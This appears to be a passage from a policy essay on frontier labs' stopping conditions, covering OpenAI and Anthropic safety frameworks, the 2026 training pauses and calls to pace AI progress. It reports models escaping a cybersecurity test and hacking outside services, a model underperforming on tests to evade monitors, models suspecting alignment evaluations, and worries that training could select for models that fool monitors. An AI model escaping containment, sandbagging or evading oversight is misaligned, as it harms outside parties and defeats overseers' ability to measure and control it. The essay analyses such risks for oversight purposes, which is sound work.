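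The new version also contains a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival would increase the danger in the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it.

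Fortune reported that the new policy divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. The clause has more conditions than the news coverage suggested, and having to admit publicly to using it is a real deterrent. But OpenAI judges the risk itself, and once a rival has released a dangerous system, the extra harm from another will usually look small. If every lab adopted the clause, the least careful lab would set the minimum for all the others. The clause is also an odd successor to OpenAI's Charter, under which a rival close to AGI was a reason to stop competing and help.

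OpenAI removed one stopping condition. In 2023 it had promised to halt development of a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, because it considers that persuasion falls outside its definition of severe harm and needs solutions across society. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond, but did not think this excused OpenAI from watching for the danger. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises the remaining rules as vague, particularly about how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide.

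### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first policy already allowed for exceptions. The company could imagine substantially loosening its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In a later version, Anthropic went further and said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and so endangered the world, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened by restating the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

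In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that it had dropped its pledge to pause. The text bears this out, with one exception. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

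- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

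Only the first of these is still a promise to wait alone. Its restart condition is strange, though, because a rival can satisfy it by catching up. Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several labs are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

The threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of progress. In July 2026 it clarified that the second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same.

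In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of the rewrite that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards envisaged for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. It also said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models came out before such studies could finish.

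The ambiguity is the most serious of these problems for anyone who wants stopping conditions, because it would remain even if every rival behaved well. It is also a reason to decide in advance what to do when results are unclear. Anthropic did roughly this with its level 3 safeguards, which it activated as a precaution in May 2025.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, though he thanked it for announcing this before it had to act on them. He quoted a forum exchange in which a critic complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Habryka recalled Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó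 hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had also used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to stricter ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change inside Anthropic, answered that labs know too little to choose binding commitments wisely and may regret them. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought the new policy was better but conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff, Thomas included, had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thought the company should still be held accountable for making the promise.

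Habryka's position seems right. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so changing it broke no rule. But the only substantial loosening it described in 2023 was a response to an extreme emergency. In 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which its own pause would leave the world less safe, had not yet arisen. If Anthropic was willing to pause only when its rivals did, it could have said so in the first version, and fewer people would have relied on the promise.

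Anthropic credits the policy with prompting it to build filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, but the policy never forced a pause. Hubinger had once thought there was a substantial chance that it would, and by April 2026 a prediction market Habryka had set up on the question stood near zero. Anthropic also changed the required safeguards. In the month it activated level 3, it narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant threats did not depend on them. That may be correct, but a lab that can redefine its safeguards shortly before they fall due can avoid a pause by doing so.

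### Conditions for changing the approach to alignment

Almost every threshold in these policies concerns what a model can do. A condition for changing course would have to concern whether the lab's method of aligning the model works, and the policies contain very little about that. OpenAI's 2023 framework has one relevant sentence, which requires "dependable evidence" that a model with critical abilities won't start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. OpenAI did not say what evidence would be dependable, or what it would do if its methods could not produce any.

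The more detailed 2025 version lists five arguments OpenAI might use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. The model may be unable to act autonomously, it may hold human values, it may reliably follow instructions, people and other AI systems may catch its bad actions, or its design may leave it no way to do damage. This is sensible engineering, because OpenAI doesn't have to depend on any single argument. It also lets OpenAI respond to evidence of bad values by relying more on monitoring. The framework requires the safety case to hold even if OpenAI finds that a model tends to undermine its safeguards, but no finding obliges OpenAI to abandon its way of training models.

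Anthropic's 2026 policy adds a public roadmap of safety goals, including alignment goals, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to reach it. The roadmap resembles the milestones Leike described for superalignment in 2023, but improves on them by requiring Anthropic to publish which goals it missed. Anthropic does not have to change its methods or slow down if it misses a goal.

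OpenAI's other statements of 2025 were broader. Early that year it wrote that the risks of some future model might become unacceptable relative to the benefits. In that case, it said it might confine the model to controlled settings or trusted users, or release things the model had made instead of the model itself. These measures limit release, so OpenAI could still use such a model internally.

That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and that this would take more technical work. This is close to the promise a listener had asked Leike for in 2023, but it names no capability level or outside judge. It also covers only deployment, although OpenAI's original plan was to run an automated alignment researcher inside the company. OpenAI added that safety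 research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems approach the ability to improve themselves. It did not say which findings would favour slowing down, or what it would do if the rest of the field carried on.

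## The pauses and calls to slow down of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Over the following weeks, OpenAI halted several kinds of work, most of them involving reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. One of the models affected was the unreleased Astra.

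| What OpenAI halted | Reason | What had to change before work resumed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | The July incident | Safer ways to run code, checked for each workload | Resumed in stages |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The July incident | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
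| Astra workloads that fell short of new security controls | Possible critical cyber abilities, from 7 August | Compliance with the controls | Many still halted on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Doubts about safeguards and alignment | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that it had restarted the largest run and was still holding back some smaller experiments. It released Astra two days later.

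### Whether a written condition caused the pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not cause the two-week pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that, according to Altman, the hacking incident had forced OpenAI to stop training. A week later, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached a Critical threshold. OpenAI had never rated an earlier model Critical, and Astra had no part in the incident, so the models that hacked Hugging Face were below the level at which the framework requires a halt. If safeguards turn out not to work, the framework requires OpenAI to check the evidence and review whether they are sufficient.

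The framework did affect Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that the model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

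At the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced a list of tighter controls and paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet them. Whether this complied with the rule depends on the meaning of "specified". If the list counts as a specification, OpenAI could end the halt on the day it began. On a stricter reading, OpenAI first needed a written Critical standard. It was still planning to update the framework on 18 August, so all work on Astra should have stopped. OpenAI could also argue that the requirement did not yet apply, because it did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September.

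The lenient reading fits the words, but it would let a company end a halt by writing a list. OpenAI still deserves credit for acting when it could not rule out the danger, more than three weeks before it was sure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company, and that OpenAI paused workloads that lacked them until those workloads complied. A threshold written in advance changed what a lab did, though it mostly led to tighter controls and a few weeks' delay.

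OpenAI put its largest run on hold for a different reason. It wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The framework sets its thresholds by what a model can do, and OpenAI had never listed misaligned behavior at this level as a reason to stop.

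OpenAI didn't say how much evidence of alignment would be enough to restart the run, or who would judge it. When the run restarted ten days later, OpenAI said that new safety and security requirements were in place. It also published promising results from a test of Astra. Researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident and planted decoy targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI could have built a restart condition on this measure, for example by requiring a new model to leave the decoys alone in a thousand consecutive tests. But it devised the test after the incident, and it did not say that restarting the run had depended on the result.

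OpenAI also changed its alignment work, without having said in advance what would lead it to do so. It applied its core techniques at more stages of training and trained models to be more honest about their actions. These changes extended its existing approach, and OpenAI did not say what result would lead it to replace that approach.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a much smaller stopping condition in the same August post. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

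Suppose the system detects at two o'clock that an agent is probing a network it has no permission to use. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes, so staff might hear of it at half past two and would have until three to investigate. If at three the engineers think the agent probably misread a badly written instruction but can't prove it, the rule requires them to stop the agent.

Under this rule, the people who want to continue have half an hour to win the argument, whereas in Leike's 2023 example of a system that was probably fine, the worried experts had to win the argument for delay again every week. The rule specifies in advance the evidence, the action, who decides, and what to do if the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI could apply the same default to a whole training run.

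The rule has no restart condition, which is a serious gap. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked what happens after the monitor catches a model hacking during training. If OpenAI discards that attempt and continues the run, he suggested, it may be selecting for models that are better at fooling the monitor. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, replied that many details still had to be worked out.

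False alarms are another difficulty. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon warned that people tire of minor or mistaken alerts and stop reading them. If false alarms keep interrupting experiments, staff will also want to narrow what counts as a critical boundary. Monitoring is already expensive, adding roughly 20 percent, by OpenAI's estimate, to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

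### Principle or self-interest

Altman presented the slowdown as a matter of principle, saying that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". Joshua Saxe, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, thought ordinary self-interest explained it, since no company wants to train models that break out of their containers, undermine their own usefulness and expose the company to lawsuits. He found this reassuring because safety would not have to depend on enlightened leaders.

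Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had little choice, but he was less reassured. He thought the company had long been less careful than even its own interests required, and was now moving towards that level of caution. He still gave it credit and called the pauses "a good first step", since a company that will not pause when it has little to lose is unlikely to do so when it has more at stake.

Mowshowitz objected mainly to OpenAI's understanding of the problem. OpenAI listed alignment, monitoring and security as three safeguards that reinforce each other. Mowshowitz thinks that alignment has to work, and that the other two can only limit the damage when it fails. Because a lab will inevitably set up some of its many training tasks badly, he wants an alignment method that can survive those mistakes. On this view, a pause spent improving monitors and sandboxes makes no progress on the central problem.

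Saxe's explanation fits the two-week pause well, because a company whose models attack outsiders during tests has to fix its testing. It fits the hold on the largest run less well, because OpenAI was delaying a model that was still some way from release. But the hold ended in August, and Altman said OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon. Being cautious mostly served OpenAI's own interests that summer, so the pauses are weak evidence of what it would do if stopping were clearly bad for business. Critics had most wanted written conditions for that case.

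On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that the company had suspended training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. Anthropic's policy promises a delay in two situations, and neither resembles this one. The most visible pauses at both labs were responses to events that their policies had not named as grounds for a halt.

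### Asking for the means to slow everyone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon be automated, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Leike, Sutskever and Schulman, whose earlier plans for OpenAI had not specified the conditions for slowing down, all signed, as did Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

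The statement does not specify what evidence should lead anyone to slow down. This may be why so many employees of rival companies could agree on it. A way to slow everyone down would be valuable even before anyone had agreed on when to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. But if governments build mechanisms for slowing down without agreeing on when to use them, they will argue over the evidence during an emergency. OpenAI had called in 2023 for public standards on when to stop a training run, and such standards would have supplied the criteria the statement lacks. Schulman wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

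In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the industry had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, but that they had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" meant.

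Under one proposal that did not depend on government action, Anthropic would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so that they could monitor its safety practices continuously. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Under nearly every stopping condition so far, the lab judges its own compliance, a weakness that outside evaluators could help address. They could check more if the lab had written down what should make it stop.

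The rest depended on coordination. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei hoped that leading labs, with government help, would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest was a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, would be harder still.

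On 30 November, Amodei set out how long the speed limit would last. His five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include a mandatory wait before a developer uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait of its own and delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the 14 days could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

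In 2022, critics asked OpenAI whether a lab with a useful AI researcher would use it for alignment or to build something stronger. Anthropic's rule is a partial answer. For two weeks after training ends, the new model can work on alignment but not on research aimed at improving capabilities. The rule limits speed, but the wait ends on schedule whatever anyone has learned about the model by then.

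Two weeks is also very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would need six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, which might give researchers time to learn something important. The actual delay could be shorter than these totals, because the lab can continue its capabilities research with the previous model during each wait.

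Amodei named one condition under which Anthropic would stop altogether. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage and disagrees with the reasoning around it. Amodei's sentence has the form of a stopping condition, but the trigger is a change in the company's beliefs, so he would have to say what could change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Without the argument, it is hard to know what evidence would count against the belief.

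### The political objections

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the campaign was a stunt before the midterm elections or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for the companies' own benefit. The challenge was fair, because any lab could slow its own models at any time. Anthropic's two-week wait and delayed training run partly meet it, though they burden the company far less than the law it proposed would.

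Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei largely accepted this, and wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian governments allowed. In effect this applies the labs' competitor clauses to countries, since the length of the slowdown depends on how close the rival is, however dangerous the models are. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

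ABC News listed competition, the pursuit of profit and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*, backed the employees' statement and called for mandatory rules, while Senator Bernie Sanders pressed for a forced pause.

### Whether tests can give enough warning

Astra is an encouraging case because OpenAI noticed the model's cyber abilities before releasing it. But the existing tests were already becoming less useful. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, and OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into its training data. Staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts then watched the model break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. Results like these are fairly easy to interpret because testers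 can check whether an exploit works.

Biological risks are harder to test, since nobody can ask a model to build a weapon and see whether it works. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer to guard against such jumps, but the company could not measure the buffer with confidence.

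A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when pushed to evade its monitors. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. But a capability threshold is useful only if the score reflects the model's real ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should respond to deliberate underperformance by finding a better test or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. That assumed limit could trigger a halt even if the test had failed to show what the model can do.

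Tests of alignment have a similar problem if the model suspects that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the figure doesn't show that the model behaved well only because of its suspicion. But good results can't rule that out either. OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after release, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A lab that makes "more evidence of alignment" its condition for restarting a training run also has to decide how much a good result counts when the model suspected a test.
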